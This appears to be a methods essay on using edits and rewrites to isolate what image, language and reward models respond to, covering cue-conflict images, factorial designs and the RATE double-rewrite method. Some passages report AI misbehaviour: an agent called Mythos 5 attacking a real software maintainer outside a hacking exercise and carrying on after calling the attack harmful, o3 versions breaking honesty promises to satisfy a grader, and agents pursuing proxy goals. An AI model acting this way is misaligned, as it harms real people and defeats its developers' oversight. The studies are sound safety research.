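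Style transfer also applies the new texture to the background, whereas in an ordinary photograph an object's texture stops at its edge. If the aeroplane takes up 30% of the picture, the clock texture covers more than three times the aeroplane's area. CNNs combine local patterns from all over an image, so the larger area gives the texture an advantage that doesn't depend on whether the network is biased towards texture or shape.

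People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may also have biased the comparison by nudging anyone in doubt towards the shape. Each of Burgert and colleagues' objections therefore implies that the design could have exaggerated the difference between CNNs and people, by pushing CNNs towards texture or people towards shape.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature of an ordinary photograph, instead of putting features in conflict, and measured how much accuracy fell. They weakened shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. They used a 3×3 grid to disrupt the overall outline and a 6×6 grid to disrupt smaller parts as well. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but is designed to keep edges sharp, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

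Networks and 20 people classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose from an alphabetical list of names, which avoided the problem with the icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained after each edit.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
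| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

All the networks are CNNs except CLIP ViT, a transformer trained on captioned pictures, whose results came closest to people's. The 6×6 shuffle harmed every network's performance by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that the earlier result may have reflected local shape in the "texture". The two ResNet50s have the same architecture, so the large difference between them must come from how they were trained.

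These edits are fat-handed too, but Burgert and colleagues measured some of the off-target changes. On another sample of 800 photographs, with almost the same filter settings, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, according to standard measures of fine detail and edges. Stronger filters removed more of both. A box blur, for example, left 19% of the texture and 36% of the shape. The 6×6 shuffle left 18% of the shape and, on these measures, all of the texture.

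The comparison is between removing about half of the texture and removing more than four-fifths of the shape, and the second edit could do more damage just because it is stronger. But the filter also removes some of the shape, which makes texture look more important than it is. If the basic ResNet50 lost accuracy in proportion to the shape removed, the filter's damage to shape would by itself account for a loss of about 18% of the original accuracy, nearly all of the 20% the model lost. We have no particular reason to expect strict proportionality, but the calculation suggests that the results still count against the texture hypothesis, even though the edits differ in strength.

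Shuffling also creates hard seams between pieces that were not adjacent in the original, a side effect that the measures did not capture. A network may do badly because its training images had no such seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge these artefacts and note that some networks may handle them better because their training included similar distortions, such as blanking out patches of a picture. That could explain part of the gap between the two ResNet50s. The choice of photographs also matters, since a ResNet50 had already classified most of them with high confidence.

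The two experiments also measure somewhat different things. A network might classify by texture when texture and shape disagree, yet lose more accuracy when shape is missing from ordinary photographs. Which features matter also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s on other kinds of images, removing colour tended to do more harm on medical images, and removing texture on aerial and satellite images. A result from one collection of photographs therefore supports conclusions only about CNNs trained on similar photographs.

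### Faces that change too much

Image generators can now make more specific edits, such as adding a smile to a photograph of a face. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied a common way to do this with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. The model receives a list of attributes, such as smiling, male and young. To edit a photograph, the researcher works backwards from the picture to the noise that would have produced it, changes one entry in the list, and runs the model forwards again.

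The new smile is often too faint, so researchers strengthen it with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the list of attributes and once without. Let p be the prediction with the list and q the prediction without it. The model then uses

q + w(p − q)

where w is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger weight exaggerates whatever difference the list makes. But the list also contains the attributes that the researcher wanted to keep. A weight chosen to strengthen the smile strengthens the person's apparent sex and age as well, and Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification.

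In one set of examples, changing a face from male to female also strengthened its smile, and adding a smile made one person look older and gave them glasses. Similarly, changing the density of the breast tissue in a mammogram added circular skin markers.

They ran classifiers on the edited pictures and calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random picture that should have an attribute higher than a random one that should not. They then reported how much the AUROC rose from its value at a guidance weight of 1. When one earlier diffusion method added or removed smiles in celebrity portraits under strong guidance, the AUROC for smiling rose by 12.9 points, but the AUROC for sex also rose by 3.0. The problem was larger in chest X-rays. When the edit changed the patient's sex, the off-target AUROC rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance, and by 9.0 and 5.7 points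 with two methods that do not use diffusion.

A rise in an off-target figure means that the edit exaggerated features the faces already had, so men looked more male and women more female. In a collection with equal numbers of men and women, these changes could cancel in the average but still mislead anyone who compared the two groups. Suppose a model that rates faces for friendliness adds 0.3 points for a smile, subtracts 0.1 for the extra masculinity and adds 0.1 for the extra femininity. The smile edit would seem to add 0.2 points for men and 0.4 for women, although the model adds 0.3 for the smile itself in both groups.

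Xia and colleagues' remedy is to use a separate weight for each group of attributes. The attributes that the edit should change, along with any that depend on them, get a large weight, while the rest get a smaller one. With p₁ as the prediction from the first group alone and p₂ as the prediction from the second, the model uses

q + w₁(p₁ − q) + w₂(p₂ − q)

In the portraits, this raised the figure for smiling by 13.1 points and lowered the one for sex by 1.5. In the chest X-rays, the off-target figure rose by 0.6 points instead of 10.7, and the target figure still rose by 7.6. Reversing an edit also gave a picture closer to the original than it did with a single weight.

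The method needs a list of attributes, correctly divided into those that should change and those that should not. Xia and colleagues treated smiling, sex and age as independent for the portraits, and sex, race and disease as independent for the X-rays. The AUROC figures cover only the listed attributes. Glasses were not listed, so only someone looking at the pictures would have noticed them.

### Moving the coin

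In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) applied the idea behind cue-conflict images to an agent's surroundings. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. Another agent, trained in a maze with cheese always in the top right corner, still tended to go to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

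These results are the paper's, but some further points follow from the design. Moving the coin changes more than its position:

- *The route.* A coin on a high ledge may take a jump that the agent never had to learn, so missing it could reflect a lack of skill. A coin lying directly in the agent's path has the opposite problem, because an agent that only runs right will collect it by accident.
- *The scenery.* During training, the coin always appeared beside the end wall. An agent might pursue coins but fail to recognise one in the middle of a level.
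- *The end of the level.* The wall now has no coin next to it, which is also new to the agent.
- *The distance.* A nearer coin gives an earlier reward, and agents usually learn to value early rewards more.

The agent still reached the end, so the unfamiliar level didn't simply disrupt its play, but it may have failed to recognise the coin. One useful check would be to train a second agent with coins in many places and then test it on the same levels. If that agent collected the coins, they would have to be visible and reachable, though the first agent might still not have learned to see them there.

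Moving the coin also doesn't separate several other possible goals. An agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading right, looking for the end wall or following the longest open path. The test is good evidence that the coin did not guide the agent, but it can't distinguish between these alternatives. The maze has the same limitation, since the top right corner is both a place and a direction. In many maze layouts, the way to the corner also passes the cheese, so the agent's route doesn't show whether it was pursuing the corner or the cheese.

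### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

The coin problem is harder with language models. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that has learned to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that has learned to do what the developers want.

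In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models had learned about each party's wishes. They trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides that treated the wishes as established facts, because a model might disbelieve wishes stated in the prompt or recognise them as a test. This edits the model instead of its input, but the reasoning is the same as in an edit test.

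Højmark and colleagues' first version was fat-handed. Its documents described the wishes of one party at a time, for example that European Union law requires a certain way of writing loops in code. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership then adopted that style, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. The documents were supposed to change what the model had learned about one party, but they also changed what it inferred about another, an effect the researchers call belief transfer.

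The solution was to have the parties disagree. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants a behaviour and the developers want its opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. Suppose the effects add up. Let g be the pull of the grader's wish, d the pull of the developers' wish, and s any side effect that both sets of documents have equally. Starting from a baseline c, the amount of the behaviour is

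grader wants it, developers don't: c + s + g − d

developers want it, grader doesn't: c + s − g + d

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2(g − d). The shared side effect s cancels, and the result is positive if the grader's wish has the larger effect.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

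Both sets of documents had a shared side effect: the early version broke fewer promises with either set than it did without them, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. The subtraction removes this side effect exactly only if the effects are additive. They may not be additive in percentages, because a rate that is already low has little room to fall, so some of the contrast between 16 and 78 points could come from the two versions' different starting rates. For the late version, the 87% was close to the rate without any documents, so nearly all of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

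Other side effects do not cancel. If the documents about the grader are more vivid or more believable than those about the developers, that difference will be present in both copies, where it increases g and looks like a preference for the grader. Højmark and colleagues matched the two sets on number of documents, total length, structure and tone. They also limited the documents to describing what each party wants and left out examples of models complying, which the model could have imitated. They say they cannot exclude other differences between the sets.

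Several of their comparisons make such differences a less likely explanation. They trained three versions of another model, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. In a test of coding style, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. If vivid documents about the grader had caused the results, the method should have pointed to the grader more often. They also measured coding style in the o3 versions across 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence tended to grow during training, while comparisons without the grader, such as users against European law, changed relatively little. If later versions simply learned more from any document, both should have grown.

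### Telling an agent that its target is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had access to the real internet without its usual safeguards against hacking, and that in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it attacked the maintainer of a real software project after describing that person as a simulated character. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

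Mythos 5 may have attacked because it mistook the maintainer, a real person, for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from it. The researchers edited a summary from just before a key step, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16, and also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

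After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays.

The edits changed more than whether the target was real. Some added that the maintainer was outside the authorised scope, some that the attack would not help to complete the exercise, and others that it was unlikely to work. Each is a separate reason to stop. If the attack rate had fallen, it would have been unclear whether the model was avoiding harm to a real person or abandoning a plan that no longer looked useful. Since the rate didn't fall, these off-target changes make the result stronger, because Mythos 5 carried on despite several reasons to stop.

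Off-target changes that encourage an attack would be more of a problem, because they could mask a real effect. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so a model reading it could infer that it had already known these facts and decided to go ahead. The published results don't show whether this happened, but the researchers could test it by delivering the same facts in a new user message. They mention that instructions about scope would more often come from a user or developer than from a summary.

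The researchers recorded only whether each replay continued the attack, so their count could also have hidden a weaker inclination to attack. It could have missed a modest fall in the rate as well, since a true rate of 90% would still produce 25 attacks in 25 replays about 7% of the time. The section telling Mythos 5 not to attack shows that editing the summary could stop the model, so the earlier result was not due to the model ignoring the summary altogether.

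The edits' effect may also not have lasted. In the 25 replays with all 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Woodward's second condition requires an intervention to switch off the other causes of its target, but something else was still changing the model's answers. The replays therefore don't show how Mythos 5 would act if it consistently treated the maintainer as real.

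The researchers checked whether the simulator had caused this drift, for instance by returning unrealistic results. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the 25 replays and rated the evidence as counting against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18, neutral in six and supporting a link in one. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of replays whether its tool results were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions that let it continue the task. They describe their evidence about the cause as fairly indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

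They also controlled for misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona", by replacing them in every condition, including the one with no further edits. When they asked whether an attack would cause harm, six of the seven models they compared often attacked despite answering that it would. When they instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

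Comparing models is also difficult because some of the newer ones more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and models that suspected this generally did not attack. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, which could mean that it gave more consideration to the maintainer or that it recognised the test. The edits themselves could raise suspicion, since repeated statements in a summary that the target is real and off limits may look like part of a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it so often treated its surroundings as simulated.

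Järviniemi and colleagues averaged their results over random selections of the edits. For models that attacked in some replays but not others, the same data could show whether the attacks depended on statements about harm, scope or usefulness.

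## Can several different edits separate the features?

Two edits that change the target feature equally, but change other features by different amounts, can show how much each feature contributes. Suppose one prompt makes the customer-service replies more polite and 25 words longer, and their average score rises by 0.6. Another prompt makes them just as polite but only 5 words longer, and the score rises by 0.2. If politeness adds t points and each word adds w,

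t + 25w = 0.6

t + 5w = 0.2

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the politeness term and leaves 20w = 0.4, so each word contributes 0.02 points. The 25 extra words account for 0.5 of the 0.6, and politeness accounts for the other 0.1. Each edit changes both features, but the researcher can separate their effects because she knows how many words each edit added, provided the effects are additive.

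The method also assumes that both rewrites are equally polite. A rewriter who can add only five words may add half as much politeness, and the score would then rise by 0.15 instead of 0.2. The equations would give 0.0375 for politeness, which is much too low. The researcher could have people rate the politeness of both rewrites and put the ratings into the equations.

In general, each edit supplies one equation, and the unknowns are the effects of all the features that the edits change. Solving for every effect takes at least as many edits as there are features. The edits must also be linearly independent, which means that nobody could reproduce one edit's changes by adding and subtracting multiples of the others'. Suppose the polite rewrites also swap in rarer words:

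| Rewrite | Politeness | Extra words | Rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 1 |

There are three edits and three features, but B's changes are the average of A's and C's, so B adds no information. Every edit swaps in one rarer word for every five words it adds, so the edits cannot separate rarity from length. They can still isolate politeness, because five times C's estimate minus A's cancels the other two features and leaves four times the effect of politeness. A researcher who cares only about the target needs a weighted combination of edits that changes the target and nothing else that affects the score.

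### When the edits are too alike

The solution can be very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the estimate for the 25-word rewrite is 0.65 instead of 0.6. Combining it with the estimate for the 5-word rewrite gives 0.0875 for politeness, which is close to the true 0.1. But suppose the other rewrite had added 24 words, with a correct estimate of 0.58. The two rewrites then differ by only one word, so the calculation attributes the whole difference of 0.07 to that word. At 0.07 per word, 25 words account for 1.75 points, which leaves −1.1 for politeness.

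Solving for t multiplies an error in the 25-word estimate by 24 in this case, but by only 0.25 when the other rewrite adds 5 words. If the two estimates have independent random errors of the same size, the researcher would need about 740 times as many pairs to estimate t equally precisely. More pairs would not help if the 0.05 came from an off-target change that nobody measured. Using the same original replies for both rewrites helps because errors that the estimates share are not multiplied. If both estimates were 0.05 too high, the estimate for politeness would also be 0.05 too high.

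Off-target changes in opposite directions are even better. A polite rewrite that was 25 words *shorter* would change the score by −0.4, and the average of −0.4 and 0.6 is the correct 0.1. An error of 0.05 in either estimate would move the average by only 0.025. However, it is hard to cut 25 words without losing content.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used two kinds of edit to test whether AI judges prefer longer answers for their length or for their completeness. In 50 pairs, the longer answer expanded the original to about 2.8 times its length and was meant to add no new facts. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was also more complete.

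All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the cut pairs, but a preference for either completeness or length would produce that result. The expanded pairs separated the two preferences. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer answer by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points, though with 50 pairs that lead could easily be chance.

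Gemini 2.5 Pro probably responds to completeness as well as length. The longer answer was about two and a half times as long as the shorter one in both kinds of pair, yet its lead with Gemini rose from 40 points with filler to 100 with real content. But cut answers also stop abruptly, and poor filler may have made some expanded answers worse, so completeness may not explain the whole difference. The size of the length effect may also depend on the judges and the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges, using a different measure, and cautions against generalising from that result.

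### Crossing the features

A researcher who can plan the edits in advance can use a factorial design, which includes every combination of the features' values. Crossing politeness with length takes four versions of each reply:

| | 80 words | 105 words |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Polite | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Polite and curt replies now have the same average length, so length cannot bias the comparison between them. The design also tests whether politeness adds the same number of points to short and long replies. If the long polite replies had scored 6.9, politeness would have added 0.1 points to short replies and 0.4 to long ones, a difference statisticians call an interaction. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) describes a similar design for prompts, with long and short versions of each role instruction so that wordiness does not distort the estimated effects of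 the roles.

The number of versions grows quickly with the number of features. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crosses three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, for 27 conditions. Ten features with two values each would need 1,024 versions of every text, and ten with three values each would need 59,049.

Running a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations saves effort. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses 16 of the 32 possible combinations to study five on-off choices in training small language models. This is enough to separate the five individual effects and the ten pairwise interactions. But the design cannot distinguish the effect of one choice from an interaction among the other four, or an interaction between two choices from an interaction among the other three. The researchers have to assume that interactions among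 three or four choices are small. If they are not, two large effects with opposite signs could cancel and look like no effect.

Another way to separate the features is to draw combinations of them at random. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 models choose among five invented hotels, each described on a short card. The researchers drew seven attributes independently, including guest rating and price. There are 432 possible cards, and each model made 3,024 choices in the main experiment. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased a hotel's chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and raising the price from $129 to $249 a night lowered it by 30.0 points.

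Random combinations give precise estimates of individual effects but less precise estimates of interactions. Baig and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect an effect of rating as small as 2.3 points, but that an interaction between rating and number of reviews would have to be at least 5.4 points. Detecting an interaction of 2.3 points would take between five and six times as much data.

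Even on these cards, adding an environmental certificate also made the card longer, because it added a line of text. The certificate raised the chance of recommendation by 11.6 points. But a line about management replying to reviews also made the card longer, and it had almost no effect (0.1 points). The card's length is therefore unlikely to explain the certificate's effect.

Hotel cards suit a factorial design because an experimenter can change the price without changing the rating. The features of ordinary prose are harder to vary separately, and some combinations will read strangely. Customers seldom receive a very polite five-word reply or a curt 300-word one, so a model may respond to the oddness of the combination. Prompts have a related problem, since too many simultaneous instructions tend to confuse a model. *TCARD* (2026) therefore limits how many components a prompt can contain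 at once, which leaves its designs only nearly balanced.

If nobody can write a natural short, polite reply, the researcher can drop that version and compare the polite and curt replies of 105 words. The three remaining versions are enough to estimate the effects of politeness and length, but not to test whether the effect of politeness depends on length. A factorial design balances only the features it crosses. If the polite versions use rarer words at both lengths, word frequency still biases the estimated effect of politeness.

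### Adjusting after the fact

Researchers who have already made their edits can often separate the features by regression. A single prompt may add 5 words to one reply and 40 to another, so each pair supplies its own equation:

change in score = t + w × (change in length) + error

Regression finds the values of t and w that best fit all the pairs. Here t is the predicted change in score for a rewrite that adds politeness but no words. Each additional measured feature, such as word frequency, adds a term to the regression. If nearly every rewrite adds 24 to 26 words, zero added words is far outside the data, so the estimate of t is as unstable as the solution from two similar edits.

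The equation assumes that the effects add up, and it requires accurate measurement. A program can count words exactly, but suppose the off-target feature were formality, as scored by a classifier, and half the variation in the measured changes were random noise. Regression would then estimate only half the true effect of formality and remove only half the bias. A naive estimate of 0.6 with a bias of 0.5 would fall to 0.35, although the true effect was 0.1.

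A less obvious assumption is that the size of the off-target change is unrelated to how much politeness matters in that reply. Suppose length has no effect on a model's score, while politeness adds 0.5 points in replies to angry customers and 0.1 in other replies. If the rewriter adds 40 words when the customer is angry and 5 otherwise, regression will estimate the effect of each word at 0.011 points and the effect of politeness at only 0.04. The researcher can prevent this by choosing at random how many words each rewrite should add.

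Adjusting for more features can make an estimate worse. Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off between how fully the adjustment describes the rest of the text and how much the texts with and without the target feature overlap. If the description is very detailed, it can be used to predict easily whether a text has the feature. Their method gives extra weight to texts for which this prediction is wrong. In the method's simplest form, a text with a 50% predicted chance of being in its actual group (with or without the feature) gets a weight of 2, while one with a 1% chance gets a weight of 100, so a few unusual texts can determine the result.

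One study tried different descriptions of Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs and compared the resulting estimates with a clinical trial. Two detailed descriptions produced by language models gave estimates outside the trial's confidence interval. Compressing each description to 200 numbers brought the estimates inside that interval. But every estimate in the comparison was so uncertain that its own interval included zero.

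In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) combine measurements with several kinds of edit to separate seven features inside reward models, including length, confidence and sycophancy. For length, they expand and shorten answers, and for verbosity, they subtract the effect of a matched control rewrite. They also reserve one variable for whatever the rewrites have in common, so that the rewriter's habits are not counted as part of any named feature. Corrections based on this analysis raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of about 7, 8 and 18 points on three tests of bias. These gains do not show that the features were fully separated, because a correction for length could improve accuracy even if it also removed some of the model's response to formatting.

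### Matching existing texts

A researcher can also find an existing text that differs from the original in the target feature and matches it on the others, rather than editing the original. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, tested this on CEBaB, the collection of restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, ambiance and noise. In one illustration, they match a review that praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter with one that praises the pizza, cosy atmosphere and service. Service is the only labelled feature on which the two reviews differ, but they also differ in dish and wording. The researchers treat style, syntax and length as unobserved in their causal graph.

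To find better matches, they trained a model to place similar reviews close together. It learned to place a review near versions in which a language model had changed only the target aspect, and near other reviews that matched it on the remaining aspects. It also learned to keep the review away from versions with the wrong aspect changed and from reviews that didn't match on the remaining aspects.

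They then estimated how much each change of aspect affected five sentiment models and compared the estimates with the effects of human edits. The table gives the average error over 24 kinds of change, using either one comparison text or the average of ten.

| Comparison text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random review with the desired value of the target | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Review that also agrees on the other aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
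| Review chosen by the trained model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Rewrite by a language model (three methods) | 0.28–0.32 | 0.24–0.29 |

Averaging ten random reviews gave a smaller error than using one review that agreed on the other aspects. Much of the error in a single match must therefore come from the peculiarities of that text, which tend to cancel out in an average. Averaging more texts eventually stops helping because the later matches are worse. In one test of the trained model, the error began to rise after about 20 matches.

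As with matched word lists, candidates become scarcer as the number of features grows. Gat and colleagues had about 730 reviews to cover the 81 combinations of four aspects with three possible values each.

The rewrites did much better than the matches, but the comparison favoured the rewrites. People had made the reference edits by changing a few words of the original, and language models edit in much the same way. If people and models made the same off-target changes, the rewrites would agree with the reference and still give the wrong estimate of the target feature's effect.

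### Generating texts from a known causal graph

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a benchmark that does not depend on human editors. It contains interviews with nurses, medical posts about symptoms and personal statements by job applicants. For each kind of text, the researchers wrote down a causal graph of at least eight concepts, then made pairs in three steps:

1. A program gives each concept a value, using equations and random noise. In the job statements, for example, gender influences education and work experience.
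2. GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a persona with details such as the applicant's motives, and a template.
3. The program changes one concept and recalculates the concepts that depend on it, keeping the noise the same. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template.

The researchers turned off random sampling in GPT-4o, so any difference between the two texts comes from the changed values. Human checkers found 94% of the intended values in the texts, though only 85% in the job statements.

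On this benchmark, matching did better than rewriting. The rewrites had an average error of 0.55, and the five matching methods, each averaging up to three texts, had errors from 0.34 to 0.51. Toker and colleagues argue that this is because language models imitate human editing well but lack information about the process that produced these texts.

Part of the difference could be that the benchmark measures total effects. Changing an applicant's education may also change their work experience, so a rewrite that changed only education would count as wrong, even though it would be the right edit for measuring the isolated effect. But this is probably not the main reason, because one of the matching methods looked for texts that agreed on all the other concepts, and its error was still only 0.45.

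A difference in style may also have put the rewrites at a disadvantage. GPT-4o wrote the originals, the reference texts and the candidates for matching, but Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the rewrites. So each rewrite could differ from its original in style as well as in the target concept.

The best matching method used a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the models being tested. Its error was 0.16 when the tested model was also a DeBERTa trained on that label, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.58 for the rewrites. Its advantage was much smaller when the tested model was unlike the one used for matching. In Gat and colleagues' test with one comparison text, a similar method did no better than choosing at random.

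LIBERTy's causal graphs don't include length or vocabulary, so if GPT-4o writes more when an applicant has more experience, the extra length counts as part of the effect of experience. The reference effects give the exact result of changing a concept and having GPT-4o write the text again, which is like measuring the effect of a particular rewriting prompt. To estimate the effect of one concept alone from such texts, a researcher would have to keep the dependent concepts at their original values, then measure and adjust for the remaining differences in length and wording.

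## Can a second rewrite cancel the unintended changes?

A researcher can adjust only for the off-target changes that somebody has measured. *RATE*, a method by David Reber, Sean Richardson and colleagues, doesn't require a list of these changes. A language model rewrites each text twice, and the researcher compares the two rewrites, so the changes the model tends to make whenever it rewrites affect both sides of the comparison.

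The researchers designed the method for reward models, which score a language model's responses. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses. If the reward model has learned to favour length instead of helpfulness, a language model trained on its scores will learn to write longer responses that may be no more helpful.

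There are three ways to estimate how much an attribute such as length affects the score:

| Method | What it compares | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset comparison | Existing responses with the attribute and existing responses without it | Whatever else differs between the two groups |
| Single rewrite | Each response and its rewrite | Whatever else the rewriter changes |
| Double rewrite | Two rewrites of the same response | Whatever else differs between the two rewrites |

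Reber and colleagues call the dataset comparison "naive", but the naive estimate from an edit test is the single rewrite.

### Rewriting there and back

The procedure has five steps:

1. Label each response according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Tell a language model to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Tell it to switch the attribute back, starting from its own rewrite.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
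5. Average the differences over all the responses.

The result compares the scores of the two rewrites and doesn't use the original's score. In one example, the original contains the phrase "compared an Orc IRL to WoW". GPT-4o writes out "in real life" and "World of Warcraft" in its longer version. When it shortens that version, it writes "real-life" and keeps the game's full name. Comparing the long version with the original would mix the effect of length with the effect of internet abbreviations. Comparing the two rewrites avoids this because neither contains the abbreviations.

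A researcher can also average separately over the responses that started with the attribute and those that started without it. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the two averages to match, since a reward model might lower a response's score more for losing courtesy than it would raise the score for gaining it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them only about $60.

### Why the errors cancel

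The proof makes two assumptions:

- *Additivity.* The score is A + B, where A depends on the target and the features that rewriting never changes (such as the language), and B depends on the features that it may change (such as punctuation).
- *No dependence on direction.* After a rewrite, the features that may change follow the same distribution whether the rewriter added the target or removed it.

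Take a curt reply. Let A₁ be the value of A when the reply is polite and A₀ its value when the reply is curt. Let B be the contribution of the changeable features in the original, B′ their contribution after the first rewrite, and B″ their contribution after the second. Then

single rewrite: (A₁ + B′) − (A₀ + B) = (A₁ − A₀) + (B′ − B)

double rewrite: (A₁ + B′) − (A₀ + B″) = (A₁ − A₀) + (B′ − B″)

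The effect of politeness is A₁ − A₀. Under the second assumption, B′ and B″ have the same average, so the error in the double rewrite averages zero. B′ − B may not average zero, because a person wrote the original and a language model wrote the rewrite.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is therefore unbiased and that its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses halves the error. The second rewrite adds random variation, but more responses reduce that too.

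If only additivity fails, the double rewrite still measures the attribute's effect, but only in text the rewriter has already processed. Suppose politeness adds 0.3 points to replies with typos and 0.1 to replies without them. If the rewriter fixes every typo, the double rewrite gives 0.1, even for a company whose replies all contain typos.

If we treat the first rewrite as the original, the double rewrite is an ordinary edit test on machine-written text, and the usual bias formula applies to whatever the *second* rewrite changes. The method cancels the changes that a rewriter needs to make only once.

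### Typos and extra words

Suppose the rewriter always fixes typos, and clean spelling is worth 0.3 points. Or suppose it leaves typos alone but adds 25 words when it makes a reply polite and cuts 25 when it makes one curt. As before, politeness is worth 0.1 points and each word is worth 0.02.

| Off-target change | Curt original | Polite rewrite | Rewritten back to curt | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
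|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes typos | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Adds or cuts 25 words | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first case, the double rewrite recovers the true effect because neither rewrite has any typos. In the second, it doesn't remove the unintended change, because that change reverses along with the politeness. The two rewrites therefore differ by the same 25 words as the original and the first rewrite.

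This is the method's main weakness, and Skalnes and colleagues' measurements of length give good reason to expect such changes.

The researcher can't tell from the scores that the double rewrite has failed in the length case. Both methods still give 0.6 if the researcher starts from polite replies instead of curt ones. Comparing each original with its second rewrite doesn't reveal the failure either. Nikolaos Ignatiadis suggested this check to Reber and colleagues, and the method grew from it. Both texts are curt, so any gap between their scores must come from off-target changes. The gap is 0.3 points in the typo case, which reveals the problem, but it is zero in the length case, so the rewriter passes the check even though the double rewrite fails.

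The researcher could count the words in the two rewrites and adjust for the difference in length by regression. But this again requires a list of features to measure.

The double rewrite removes accidental changes that go in the same direction in both rewrites, but it keeps changes that come with politeness, such as length, in whatever amounts the rewriter makes them. Its 0.6 is therefore a correct answer if the question is about the effect of politeness as this rewriter produces it, but not if the question is about the effect of politeness with length fixed.

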